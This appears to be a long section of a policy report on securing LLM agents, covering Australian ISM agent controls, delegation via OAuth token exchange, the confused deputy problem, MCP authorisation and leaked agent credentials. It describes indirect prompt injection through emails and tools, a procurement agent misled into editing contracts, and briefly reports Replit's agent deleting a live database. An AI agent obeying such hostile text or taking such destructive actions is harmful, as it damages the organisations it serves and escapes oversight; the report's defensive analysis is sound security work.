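The ISM has numbered controls, and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) updates the manual every quarter. *Using the cyber security framework* (ASD, 2026) describes it as ASD's considered advice. According to IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence* (2026), the manual's first AI controls were narrow, dealing with prompt injection and with storing models in file formats that cannot run code. The December 2025 edition added many more, including checks on the integrity of models and training data, limits on the resources a model can consume, and fine-grained permissions.

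In March 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) added a principle that makes the board or executive committee accountable for keeping AI secure, controllable and under human supervision (*March 2026 changes*, 2026). The June edition introduced controls for organisations that use AI applications. One of them, ISM-2112, stops applications that process classified data from reaching external public sources directly, because a web search could reveal part of a classified prompt.

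The early controls left a gap because ISM-1924 calls for AI applications to examine user prompts for attacks, but the hostile text in an indirect prompt injection arrives in an email, document or web page. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) addressed this in September 2026. ASD's *September 2026 changes* (2026) lists 44 new controls, seven of them specifically for agents. The first three of these seven appear in full in ASD's *Guidelines for system access* (2026) and the other four in ASD's *Guidelines for software development* (2026).

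| Control | What an organisation must do to meet it |
|---|---|
| ISM-2133 | Give each AI agent a unique identity, distinct from staff accounts and from other agents |
| ISM-2134 | Develop, implement and maintain a register of AI agents, and verify it regularly |
| ISM-2135 | Record each agent's identifier, owner, business purpose, identities, accounts, credentials, tools, permissions and accessible data |
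| ISM-2156 | Restrict agents to the minimum tools, functions and permissions that their purpose requires |
| ISM-2157 | Limit each tool to what both the user's access and the agent's own authority for the task permit |
| ISM-2158 | Treat external content as untrusted throughout, mark it off from system instructions, and prevent it from overriding instructions, policies, permissions or approval requirements |
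| ISM-2159 | Log all tool calls, external requests and outputs centrally, in enough detail to investigate an incident |

ISM-2133 rules out the common shortcut of running an agent under its user's account. With separate identities, an investigator can tell the user's actions from the agent's. ISM-2157 stops the agent from gaining access that its user lacks. An employee who cannot delete firewall logs could not get an agent to delete them either, so the control directly addresses the confused deputy problem. An agent authorised only to read invoices cannot change suppliers' bank details, even if the finance officer using it can.

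ISM-2158 is harder to satisfy. An organisation can stop an email from changing the agent's access controls or tool permissions, because ordinary software outside the model enforces them. It cannot give the same assurance that an email will never override the system instructions, because those work only if the model follows them. The Australian Signals Directorate accepts that cleaning and marking off external text cannot eliminate indirect prompt injection. An assessor could reasonably ask for proof that the access controls and tool permissions are enforced, and for test results on the model's behaviour.

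ASD also strengthened its rule on human approval. In June, ASD used ISM-2113 to ask organisations to configure AI applications to flag actions the organisation considered risky. Since September, it has called for human approval before any sensitive or high-impact action. The examples in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for system hardening* (2026) include changing privileges, disabling security controls, making financial commitments and sending data outside the system. The approver should see the proposed action, its target, the data it would disclose and the expected consequences. ASD suggests that two people approve exceptionally serious actions.

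This differs from the joint guidance, which would keep agents away from sensitive tasks altogether. An agency that follows the ISM could let an agent prepare a payment as long as a person approves it, whereas a strict reading of *Careful adoption* would rule out using the agent for that task. The ISM's approach is more practical for organisations that already use agents, but it relies heavily on the approver.

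Other September controls apply to agents without naming them. ASD now asks that applications use short-lived credentials in preference to permanent ones and not share credentials. It also says that only administrators should be able to connect outside applications to an organisation's accounts, and that organisations should review these connections at least every six months. These rules address the weakness behind the Salesloft Drift thefts. A review might have led some customers to disconnect Drift or narrow its permissions, though it would not have protected the tokens Salesloft held.

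ASD marks all these AI controls as not applicable to the Essential Eight. An organisation can therefore reach Maturity Level Three without an agent register, human approval for agents' actions or a log of tool calls. The Essential Eight also largely omits least privilege. It leaves out the ISM control that limits ordinary accounts to what their users need, and includes the general equivalent for privileged accounts only at Level Three. The agent in the invoice task cannot alter security controls, so it would probably have an ordinary account, and no level of the Essential Eight would prevent its owner from letting it read everyone's mail.

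The Australian Signals Directorate states that controls on users also cover non-human users, including AI agents, unless they apply specifically to people. In September it changed "users" to "human users" in 37 controls, including the Level One rule that administrators have a separate account for privileged work. It did not narrow the Level One rule that keeps privileged accounts off the internet, email and web services, so that rule still covers agents with administrative rights. An agent that can change server settings and also read incoming email would therefore need explicit authorisation to go online, and its online access would have to be strictly limited. If organisations apply this rule to their agents, it would block one of the most dangerous combinations.

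| | Essential Eight | Joint guidance | AI and agent controls in the ISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Multi-factor authentication for people; long, unique credentials for service accounts | Separate keys or certificates for each agent; credentials that expire with the job | Separate identity for each agent; short-lived, unshared credentials for applications |
| Programs | Only approved software may run | Allow list of tools and versions; proof that the agent's code is unmodified | Minimum set of tools; verified source and integrity of models |
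| Actions | Limits on privileged accounts, but no check on each action | Central check on each request; human approval for high-impact actions | Human approval for sensitive actions; central log of tool calls |

### What will replace the Essential Eight

ASD has begun to replace the Essential Eight, but it has not settled how the new framework will treat agents. Its consultation closed on 12 July 2026. IDM's *ASD Flags Next Generation of Essential Eight* (2026) reports that ASD proposed a series of guides based on the ISM, the first of which would be a revised Essential Eight for enterprise IT. In Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight cybersecurity guidance*, ASD's Jayden Cooke says the series moves away from relying only on prescriptive technical controls. It sets out principles and gives organisations more freedom in how to meet them.

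Organisations will report their security area by area under the new framework, ASD Essentials, according to iTnews' *ASD's Essential Eight replacement moves away from maturity ladder*, and government agencies will be assessed against both ASD Essentials and the Essential Eight next year. iTnews describes the scores as ratings of effectiveness, but Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026) describes them as maturity ratings for each area.

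The dates for retiring the Essential Eight are an official's forecast from an interview. Chris Horlyck of ASD told iTnews in June 2026 that ASD would probably begin to phase it out in 12 months and retire it in 24, around the middle of 2028. Horlyck named enterprise IT, operational technology (the systems that run industrial equipment) and cloud as the first three chapters, and described one on agentic AI only as a possibility.

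A framework built on principles could suit agents better than the present list. A rule about Microsoft Office macros does not cover a script that a model writes, but a principle that only trusted code should run would cover both. However, principles also make it easier for organisations to claim compliance when their measures are weak, and make their results harder to compare. In the meantime, an organisation can take the agent controls directly from the ISM. ASD bases the new series on that manual, and Horlyck said that existing investment in the Essential Eight would remain relevant.

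### NIST's overlays and the wider standards

NIST is further from usable guidance on agents. It announced its overlay project in August 2025 and renamed it Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) on 20 October 2026, after an executive order of 29 September required US executive agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2026) proposes overlays for generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and the developers of AI systems.

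The predictive overlay is the only one with an annotated outline, which NIST released for discussion in January 2026. Predictive models estimate or classify things, such as the chance that a transaction is fraudulent. They do not call tools in a loop, so the outline offers little help with an agent's permissions. NIST lists no draft of either agent overlay on its project page. For now, organisations that use SP 800-53 have to work out for themselves how to adapt its controls to agents, and two organisations may adapt the same control quite differently.

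In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds working demonstrations of security products, published a concept paper on how existing identity and authorisation standards could apply to software agents. The paper proposes a project and invites comments, but sets no requirements.

ETSI's EN 304 223 is a finished standard that grew out of a voluntary British code of practice. Its 13 principles run from the design of an AI system to its retirement. A buyer can make the standard binding between the parties by writing it into a contract. Because it applies to AI systems of all kinds, it covers tool calls and delegated permissions in less detail than the joint guidance or the ISM.

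OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications lists risks including hijacked goals, misused tools, abused identities, unexpected code execution and rogue agents. Teams can use it to decide what to test, but it does not define a minimum acceptable level of security. The Australian Signals Directorate refers developers to it for more detail on agents' risks.

The Digital Transformation Agency focuses on how Australian agencies should design an agent and recover when it fails. It asks them to list every tool, programming interface and protocol the agent will use, and to plan automatic rollbacks and alerts. They should also set minimum technical requirements for kill switches, which stop an agent, and link each switch to an operational control. A kill switch can work by revoking the agent's credentials, as the Hugging Face incident showed, but this cannot stop work that needs no credentials.

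### What vendors leave to their customers

An organisation that buys an agent can meet only some of these recommendations itself. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give design advice to developers, development advice to developers and vendors, and deployment and operation advice to vendors and operators. Four of the seven agent controls in the ISM are in its guidelines for software development. A customer can restrict the tools in a finished product if the vendor offers the setting, but cannot change how the product separates emails from system instructions.

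Cloud companies divide responsibility for security between themselves and their customers by layer. Amazon Web Services (AWS) is responsible for the buildings, hardware and software that run its services, and customers are responsible for what they put there, including their data and the permissions they grant. For AI, Microsoft distinguishes the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and how people use the application. With a finished assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft handles most of the platform and application, while the customer controls who may use it and what those people can open. A customer that builds its own agent on a hosted model is also responsible for the agent's tools and instructions.

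In 2025, Google set three principles for agents: each should have a known human controller, limited powers and actions that people can observe. Customers who build on Google's services still have to apply these principles by choosing the controller, permissions and logs.

OpenAI and Anthropic have given users more direct instructions. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it advised people to connect only the services that a task needed. Anthropic released computer use, a feature that lets its Claude models operate a desktop, in 2024. It originally told developers to run the feature in an isolated environment with minimal privileges, keep login details away from the model, restrict it to an allow list of websites, and have a person confirm consequential actions.

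All five companies leave the choice of permissions largely to the customer. This is partly unavoidable, because a vendor cannot know which mailbox a finance agent needs. But the customer cannot easily check how well the model resists hostile text or how securely the vendor stores tokens, so it should ask the vendor for evidence on both before deciding how much access to grant.

Customers sometimes have to repair damage that was the vendor's fault. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak itself, but Salesloft's customers had to do much of the work after the Drift thefts. An organisation should therefore decide in advance who will revoke access, preserve logs and notify those affected, even when the vendor runs the entire service.

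### Extending old frameworks or writing new ones

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners support extending existing frameworks to LLM agents. The case for doing so is strongest for the ordinary software around the model. A separate AI framework could make two teams responsible for the same server, or lead each to assume that the other had patched it. Existing frameworks also have trained assessors and established reporting.

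Australia's Department of Home Affairs gives similar advice on defending against attackers who use AI. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* describes an advisory in which the department told agencies they did not need the most advanced models to stay protected and directed them instead to the Essential Eight and the ISM. That is sensible advice for agencies that have yet to patch their systems, but it does not settle whether those basics are enough for an agency that runs its own AI agents.

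Critics argue that the older lists do not fit the new risks. Cyber strategist Ghaith Kayed told IDM that the Essential Eight was built for conventional malware, phishing and privilege escalation, in which an intruder gains higher access rights. He proposes an "Essential Ten" that adds controls for the integrity of AI systems and the origin of data. These would help against a tampered model or poisoned training data, but much less against an uncompromised model with excessive permissions, which was the problem when Replit's agent deleted a live database.

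CAISI chose a different scope for its 2026 request for comment, limiting it to risks that arise from the model itself. An organisation would find that scope hard to apply because a single attack can exploit both the model and conventional weaknesses. For example, a poisoned email can cause an agent to reveal an ordinary password.

The September 2026 ISM suggests that a large catalogue can cover agents without a new framework. ASD placed the agent register beside its rules for user accounts and extended its controls on untrusted input to the text that agents retrieve. Whether to add agent controls to the short baseline is a harder choice. Most organisations implement the baseline first and the government measures them against it, so an agency under pressure to raise its score has little reason to adopt controls that are only in the catalogue. But adding all seven would make the baseline longer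 and harder to meet, when most federal entities already fall short of Level Two. ASD could start by requiring the register and separate identities, since an organisation cannot limit or switch off agents that it does not know it has.

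## Under whose identity and authority should an agent act?

An agent should normally have its own identity and act for a named user, with only the permissions that the user and the agent both hold and the task requires. The ISM now recommends a separate identity for each agent. This lets an organisation see which agent opened a file, but not whether the agent should have opened it for the user who asked.

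### Four ways to identify an agent

When an agent calls a target system, such as a mail server or an accounting system, the credential it presents determines what the system allows it to do. Organisations use four arrangements, which differ in whose credential the agent presents.

| Arrangement | Identity the target system receives | What the log records | How to withdraw access |
|---|---|---|---|
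| Borrowed login | The user | The user's name only | Reset the user's credentials and revoke every session and token, which also interrupts the user |
| Shared service account | The shared account | The account, but not which agent or person used it | Disable the account, which stops everything else that relies on it |
| Agent's own identity | The agent | The agent, but not who asked | Disable that agent |
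| Own identity, acting for a named user | The agent and the user | Both names | End one user's delegation, or disable the agent for everyone |

Letting an agent use a person's login is the quickest option to set up. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) calls this sharing of credentials the most pressing security threat to agent systems. Members have told the foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, that private equity firms run assistants that log in to email and SharePoint as partners of the firm, and that insurers have agents that decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. These reports show that the practice has reached sensitive work, but they don't establish how common it is.

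The insurer's log could not show whether the adjuster or the agent had decided a disputed claim. Rate limits and anomaly detection also work less well, because they are designed for credentials that each belong to one actor with steady habits.

Resetting the user's password may not end the agent's access. Many applications connect to accounts through OAuth, a standard that lets an application use a token instead of the person's password. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Identity and access management* (2026) warns that such tokens can keep working after a reset. It asks organisations to also revoke active sessions and refresh tokens (credentials used to obtain new access tokens) when they reset a password.

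A shared service account spares the user this disruption, but its permissions have to cover every job that uses it. If an invoice agent shares an account with a reporting agent and a nightly backup program, staff cannot disable the account when the invoice agent misbehaves without also stopping the backups, so they may hesitate to do it. The ISM allows shared accounts only under strict control, and only if the organisation can still identify each user of the account. For agents, this means keeping a separate record of which agent used the account each time.

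Giving an agent its own identity avoids both problems and suits work that nobody requests individually, such as a nightly comparison of two ledgers. But when someone does request the work, the log does not show who asked, and the target system applies the same permissions for every requester.

Naming both the agent and the user closes this gap if the target system can handle both. An older system may accept only one account. The organisation could then put a gateway in front of it to check and record the user, but anyone who can reach the system directly will avoid the check.

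### How a user delegates authority to an agent

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet, set out one method in 2020. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, also known as RFC 8693, relies on an authorisation server, a service that checks identities and issues access tokens. In the invoice task, the exchange could work like this:

1. The finance officer logs in with a password and a code from a phone, and receives a token that identifies the officer.
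2. The agent's software proves the agent's identity with a separate credential.
3. When the model requests a payment entry, the software sends both credentials to the authorisation server. The officer's is the subject token and the agent's is the actor token. The software also names the accounting system and asks for permission to create payment entries there.
4. The server checks both credentials, then decides whether this agent may act for this officer and with that permission. The officer's token can itself list who may act for the officer.
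5. The server issues a new token for the accounting system.
6. The accounting system checks the new token, creates the entry and logs both names.

The new token contains a few labelled fields, which the authorisation server signs so that nobody can change them unnoticed.

| Field | Value in this example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` | Finance officer | The user whose authority the agent is using |
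| `act` | Invoice agent | The party that is acting now |
| `aud` | Accounting system | The system that should accept the token |
| `scope` | Create payment entries | What the token permits |
| `exp` | A date and time | When the token expires |

RFC 8693 also allows impersonation, in which the new token identifies only the user. The accounting system would then log the same entry as if the agent had used the user's login. A vendor's statement that its product supports token exchange therefore doesn't establish whether the logs will identify the agent. A buyer can find out by asking for a sample log entry.

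Even a token that names both the officer and the agent shows only that the officer authorised the agent, not that the officer wanted this payment. If a hostile email prompted the payment, the log would correctly name the officer and the agent but not the email's sender. The Better Identity Coalition, an industry group, has asked for audit records that separate human intent from agent execution, according to a summary by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. Token exchange supplies the two identities, but an organisation also has to keep the officer's original request and link it to each tool call.

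### How an agent proves its own identity

Step 2 assumes that the agent already has its own credential. A person could create a password and copy it into the agent's settings, but an attacker might find it there. With workload identity, the infrastructure instead identifies a running program by what it is and where it runs.

SPIFFE, an open standard for workload identity, gives each program a name made up of the organisation's domain and a path such as "finance/invoice-agent". When the program starts, it requests proof of this name from a service on the same computer. The service uses the operating system or cloud platform to check details such as the account the program runs under and the software image it came from. If these details match an entry that administrators have registered, the program receives a signed certificate or token that other systems can verify.

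SPIFFE identifies the program, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions and what it reads. The OpenID Foundation notes that two agents built on the same model can behave very differently in different contexts, and that there is no standard way to record the difference. If the finance and legal departments run the same agent program, administrators have to register it separately for each department, or both agents will share an identity and its permissions. SPIFFE also does not identify the user, so an organisation would still need token exchange or something similar to add the officer's name.

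### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many agents connect to tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. An MCP server offers the tools, and an MCP client in the agent's software calls them. The current rules, in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), date from 28 July 2026 and apply OAuth to these connections.

If a client calls a protected server without a token, the server rejects the call and should state which scopes (named permissions, such as `files:read`) it needs. The client opens a browser, where the user logs in and approves the request, and the authorisation server issues a token. The client must name the MCP server the token is for, and that server must reject any token meant for another server and must not pass on other services' tokens. If every server follows these rules, a malicious document tool cannot use the token it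 receives to access the payroll server.

But authorisation in MCP is optional, and these rules cover only connections over HTTP, the protocol that web services use. A server that runs on the user's computer and exchanges text directly with the client should instead take its credentials from its environment, the settings it receives when it starts. On a developer's laptop, those credentials may be the developer's own keys, so the agent would be using the developer's login.

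Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening*, written shortly before the July release, argues that agent identity, delegation, per-request authorisation and audit all remain outside the specification. Tigera sells security software, so it benefits if customers believe this. The published rules support the claim about delegation, because they do not cover how the authorisation server works or require a token to name the agent alongside the user. Two organisations could therefore both fully comply with MCP even if only one logs the agent's name.

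### The confused deputy

If a target system checks only the agent's permissions, anyone who can influence the agent benefits from those permissions. Norm Hardy named this the confused deputy problem in 1988, after an incident with a compiler. The compiler had permission to write to the directory that held its owner's billing records. A user without that permission told it to save output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

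The procurement agent described earlier, which an attacker exploits through a minor tool, is a modern equivalent. In the example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, the attacker sends the agent carefully worded requests, and the agent carries them out with its own privileges. The contract system accepts the resulting request because it is valid and comes from an agent authorized to change contracts. Other agents rely on the procurement agent's output and may also act on the altered contract.

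The contract system could have blocked the edit if the request had identified the user the agent was working for. Suppose the agent was preparing a report for a junior buyer, who can read contracts but not change them. A check on the buyer's permissions would have blocked the edit. If the agent was working for a procurement manager, who can change contracts, the same check would have allowed it, even though the manager had asked only for a list of late deliveries, which requires no editing.

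### Permissions that the user, agent and task share

ISM-2157, from the Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026), already applies this reasoning to an agent's tools. Written out with the agent's standing permissions and the task's needs as separate sets, the rule is:

effective permissions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ task's permissions

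The symbol ∩ means intersection, the items that belong to every set. Suppose an organisation has 200 folders. An employee may open 3 of them, and the agent, which serves many departments, may open 120. The employee asks the agent to summarise one folder that both may open.

| Permissions checked | Folders the agent can open for this employee |
|---|---|
| Agent's only | 120 |
| User's only | 3 |
| User's and agent's | At most 3 |
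| User's, agent's and task's | 1 |

When the system checks only the agent's permissions, the employee can use the agent to reach at least 117 folders that they cannot open themselves. An employee who means no harm could ask what is planned for their team next year and receive a summary of a confidential redundancy plan.

Checking only the user's permissions removes that danger but bypasses limits set on the agent itself. One of the employee's three folders might contain medical records that the organisation never wants to send to a model. The folder's owner would have left it out of the agent's 120, but the user-only check would still let the agent read it.

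Even if an agent can open only the folders that both it and the user have permission to open, hostile text in the requested folder could still direct it to the others. The EchoLeak flaw was of this type. The task limit protects those other folders, but the agent could still misreport the requested folder's contents, or send them elsewhere if it has a tool for doing so.

The same rule applies to operations. If the employee can edit a folder but the agent can only read it, the agent may read the folder on the employee's behalf but not edit it.

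The task's permissions have to come from outside the model, because a model that sets its own limits after reading hostile text could widen them for the attacker. Ordinary software can set them when the employee selects a folder, before the model reads anything in it. OAuth scopes are often too coarse to limit access to one folder. A scope such as `files:read` covers files in general, so the document system or a gateway has to enforce the folder limit.

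Some tasks, such as a nightly job, have no user. Only the agent's and task's permissions limit what such a job can do, so the organisation should keep the agent's own permissions small. An agent that starts work whenever an email arrives needs more care, because if its software treats the mailbox owner as the user, a stranger's message starts a task with the owner's access.

Limiting an agent to its user's permissions can also block legitimate work. For example, a manager may need the average salary in a department without being allowed to see anyone's pay. An agent with only the manager's permissions could not calculate it. The organisation could offer a fixed tool that reads the salaries under its own authority and returns only the average, so the agent would not need access to the payroll folder.

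### Chains of agents

When one agent passes work to another, each step should keep or narrow the authority it received. Suppose the employee's agent needs two of the three folders and hands part of the job to a research agent, which asks a third agent to summarise a single folder. The summarising agent works for the whole organisation and could open 150 folders under its own identity, but for this job it should have access only to the folder it was asked to summarise. If the document system checked only the summarising agent's identity, that agent could open all 150 folders, more than the first agent could reach.

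The OpenID Foundation warns that agents can accumulate privileges by impersonating other agents. For example, if one agent has access to email and another to financial systems, an agent that can impersonate both gains access to both. The Foundation also argues that existing token formats do not clearly show the origin of a request that has passed through several agents, so the final service may be able to identify only the last agent.

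RFC 8693 partly answers that complaint, because a token can list the earlier agents inside its `act` field. But the standard treats those names as information only. The target system bases its decision on the user, the agent now acting and the permissions in the token. Any narrowing of permissions therefore has to happen when the authorisation server issues each new token. RFC 8693 leaves that to the server's policy, so an administrator has to configure the server to refuse any request for more than the incoming token allows.

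MCP's ban on passing tokens along helps by requiring a new decision at each step, but it does not specify what the new credential should permit. A tool server that cannot forward the user's token might call the next service under its own powerful account and become another confused deputy. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want each delegation to have an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants, and would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. An investigator could use the recorded chain to find the step at which authority increased.

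### What multi-factor authentication proves

In September, ASD changed "users" to "human users" in most of the ISM's multi-factor authentication controls, so those controls do not cover an agent that logs in with its own key or certificate. When an agent borrows a person's login instead, the person completes the login properly and the agent takes over the session. An assessor who looked only at the login could then mark the control as met.

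Multi-factor authentication proves that somebody had both factors at login, but not who holds the resulting token later or whether the person who logged in wants how it is used. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that attackers can capture tokens with malicious software or a fake login page that relays traffic, then replay them to bypass multi-factor authentication. It recommends binding each token to the device on which it was issued. This would stop a thief from using the token on another computer, but it would not stop an agent that follows hostile text, because the agent uses its token from the right device.

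Attackers can also trick a person into authorising the attacker's session. Some programs without a convenient login screen use a device code, which the user enters on a phone or laptop to approve access. An attacker can start a session and send the code to a victim, who enters it, completes multi-factor authentication and gives the attacker access. ASD recommends disabling device code login unless the organisation needs it. An organisation that wants it for command-line agents should restrict it to the accounts and devices involved.

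Letting an agent use a person's login also weakens session limits. ASD asks for a session to lock after 15 minutes of human inactivity, or after 12 hours in total. Because the first limit refers to human inactivity, an agent's clicks should not keep the session open, but a service that receives only the user's identity cannot distinguish them from the user's.

Giving the agent a second factor would add little security. Its software could store the secret that generates phone codes alongside the password, but then one compromise would expose both. Multi-factor authentication is more useful when a person grants an agent authority or agrees to extend it, because that person is present and has a specific decision to confirm.

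### Administrative agents that browse the web

The Essential Eight bars privileged accounts from accessing the internet, email and the web. This restriction also applies to agents, unless the organisation authorises an exception. ASD counts an account as privileged if it can alter or get around security controls, even when its other powers are limited. An agent that can edit firewall rules therefore counts as privileged, even if nobody thinks of it as an administrator.

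This rule conflicts with one of the obvious uses for an agent. Server administrators often read an error message, search the web for it and apply a fix. An agent that did the same would read strangers' text while holding administrative rights. Under the exception, the organisation could authorise the access and limit it to a few websites. That would reduce the exposure, but a vendor's support forum also contains text from strangers.

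Splitting the job between two agents fits the rule better. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". The reader would search the web without administrative rights, and the actuator would change the servers without web access. Messages between them need strict limits, because a free-text summary could contain a hostile instruction. The organisation could allow only a package name and version number, which ordinary software would check against a list of approved updates. The agents could then no longer apply an unusual fix described on a forum, so a person would have to handle those cases.

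An administrative agent may break the rule even if it never browses the web, since many agents send their text to a model that an outside company hosts. If the privileged account makes that connection, it is using the internet. The surrounding software can instead call the model from an ordinary account and use the privileged account only to carry out approved tool calls.

Other requirements for administrators carry over to agents more easily, because they do not depend on the user being a person. Level Two requires administrative work to go through jump servers, intermediate computers that all such connections must pass through. An organisation can log an agent's commands there and disconnect the agent. At Level Three, administrators receive their rights only when they need them. This gives an agent less time to misuse them, but an agent granted rights for "server maintenance" can still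 do anything those rights allow until they expire.

### When nobody knows what a task will need

The main objection to this approach is that narrow permissions are hard to set before an open-ended task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners themselves say agents can pursue "underspecified objectives". If a manager asks an agent why supplier costs have risen, nobody knows at the start whether the answer is in the invoices, the contracts or somebody's email. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that hosts MCP, also expects tasks to require more privileges as new information appears.

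An agent can start with few permissions and request more when it needs them. In MCP's step-up process, a server that receives a token without the necessary scope refuses the call and should name the missing scope. The client then requests a new token, which the user may have to approve. If an agent that is checking invoices suddenly asks for payroll access, the request also gives the user a reason to check what the agent has been reading.

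Under the current Model Context Protocol rules, a client should request new scopes together with those it requested before, so that it keeps the permissions it needs for other work. In the supplier task, an agent that began with invoices and moved on to contracts and email would end with access to all three. The joint guidance instead recommends that organisations set privileges for each sub-task and revoke elevated rights as soon as it finishes. An organisation can reconcile the two by giving each sub-task a separate token, but this requires more approvals, and users may start approving frequent requests without reading them.

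Whether a client starts with minimal permissions also depends on the server. If the server does not state which scopes a call needs, the client should request every scope the server lists as supported. That list is supposed to contain only the scopes needed for basic use, but a careless developer might include all of them.

The guidance also recommends phased deployment. An organisation could run the agent on the supplier task with read-only access to a small set of records, log what it uses, and then widen or trim its permissions. This works well for recurring tasks but helps less with a question that someone asks only once.

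The objection also applies only to the part of the rule about the task. Even if nobody can define the task for the employee with three folders, the agent can open no more than three, compared with 120 under its own permissions alone. The user's permissions give much less protection when the user is senior. If an executive may open 190 of the 200 folders, the executive's permissions still leave the agent with access to at least 110 of its 120. In that case the organisation has to define the task more closely or reduce the number of folders the agent itself may open.

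## How should an agent's keys and tokens be stored, issued and revoked?

An organisation should keep long-lived secrets where neither the model nor the programs it runs can read them, and give agents tokens that expire within minutes. Where possible, a separate service should attach the credential to each request so the agent never holds it. These measures make credentials much harder to steal, but an agent that follows hostile instructions can still misuse its access while it is working.

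A secret here means a password, key or token that works for anyone who has a copy. Narrow permissions limit what a thief can do with a stolen secret, but they do not make it harder to steal.

### Where secrets leak

A developer who connects an agent to a service often creates a key on the service's website and pastes it into a file. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) notes that popular setup guides for MCP servers often recommend putting keys in configuration files or command-line arguments. If the developer later publishes the project, they publish the key too.

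Other developers put the key in an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts. This keeps the key out of the code, but programs that the agent starts normally inherit the variable. The instructions for many agent frameworks call for storing keys this way, unencrypted, according to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026). An audit of healthcare agents in *Caging the Agents* (2026) found keys in shell start-up files, in the agents' workspaces and in configuration files that any account on the computer could read.

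An agent's keys can also end up in the model's context (the text the model receives as input), which conventional software does not have. A key enters the context when a user pastes it into a chat or a tool includes it in a result. The agent's software may then copy it into the conversation history, long-term memory, logs and error reports. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) points out that one paste can therefore create several lasting copies before the agent makes any request. The model may also write the key into a program, which a developer then saves to a shared repository.

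Debugging messages are a common cause of leaked credentials. Programmers often print a value to check that their code works, then forget to remove the print statement. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. One skill for Google Workspace printed the user's access and refresh tokens. The agent's software captured the output and added it to the model's context, so anyone who could question the agent could ask for the tokens.

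### How many secrets leak

Chen and colleagues made the best measurement that does not come from a security company. They took a random tenth of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, an online marketplace, in February 2026. They searched the instructions and code for signs of credentials, then ran 3,156 suspicious skills in isolated containers containing fake keys. Three researchers reviewed the 1,427 that behaved suspiciously and concluded that 437 leaked credentials through carelessness and 83 were malicious.

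Together these make up 3.1 per cent of the sample. The true share may be higher, because the researchers never ran skills that passed the initial search. Even at 3.1 per cent, an agent with 20 randomly chosen skills has about a 46 per cent chance of including at least one that leaks. Debugging messages and similar output accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 problems in the careless skills.

The other large measurements come from companies with a commercial interest in the problem. GitGuardian sells secret scanning, and *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites figures from Astrix, which is also a security company.

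| Source | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 17,022 agent skills | Code search, test runs with fake keys, manual review | 520 skills leaked credentials |
| GitGuardian (sells secret scanning) | MCP configuration files on public GitHub, 2025 | Automated search, then a check of which secrets still worked | 24,008 different secrets, of which 2,117 were confirmed valid |
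| GitGuardian (sells secret scanning) | About 1.94 billion public GitHub commits (saved code changes), 2025 | Comparison of commits that listed Claude Code as co-author with the overall average | 3.2% of Claude Code commits leaked a secret, against 1.5% overall |
| Astrix (security company), cited by Ganesan | 5,205 open-source MCP servers | Analysis of how each server authenticates | 53% relied on static keys or personal tokens; 8.5% used OAuth |

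The MCP figure is a count, so it does not show how likely a configuration file is to contain a secret. The number of working secrets is probably an undercount, because a scanner cannot test every type of password or key.

The comparison between Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and human authors needs more care because the gap seems to have closed by the end of 2025. GitGuardian reports that Claude Code commits peaked at 31 leaked secrets per 1,000 in August and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for human authors. The annual rate of 3.2 per cent is higher than that monthly peak, so the company must have calculated the two figures differently. Claude Code commits were also about twice as long as human ones for much of the year, which gave each one more room for a mistake, and a developer still decided whether to publish it.

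Chen and colleagues found signs of AI assistance in 72 per cent of the skills with keys written into their code. This is weak evidence that AI assistance caused the leaks without the equivalent figure for skills that did not leak.

### Four ways to supply a credential

Organisations can supply an agent's credentials in four main ways, which differ in what an attacker could copy from the agent.

| Arrangement | What the agent's software holds | What a thief could do with a copy |
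|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key in a file | The key, at all times | Use the service until someone revokes the key |
| Vault that hands over the key | The key, once the agent has requested it | The same |
| Short-lived token for each task | A token | Use the service until the token expires |
| Credential broker | Permission to send requests through the broker | Nothing outside the broker, if the broker checks who is calling |

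A vault is an encrypted store that releases secrets to approved programs. It keeps keys out of ordinary files, records who requested them and gives administrators one place to replace them. But once an agent has a long-lived key from the vault, a badly written tool can print it as easily as if it had come from a file. Members of the OpenID Foundation have seen vaults that held tokens that lasted four months for agents to use.

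With short-lived tokens, the agent's software proves its identity at the start of a task, as described in the previous section, and receives a token for that task. The OpenID Foundation recommends that most agent tokens expire within minutes and that organisations treat permanent API keys, which programs use to call a service, as obsolete. However, in March 2026 the foundation noted that most companies that host language models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, still required an API key for direct access. An organisation that wanted to keep those keys away from its agents had to put a gateway between the agents and the model host.

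### What a short lifetime achieves

A token that lasts 15 minutes is usable for a tiny fraction of the time of a key that lasts a year:

15 minutes ÷ (365 × 24 × 60 minutes) = 15 ÷ 525,600 = 1/35,040

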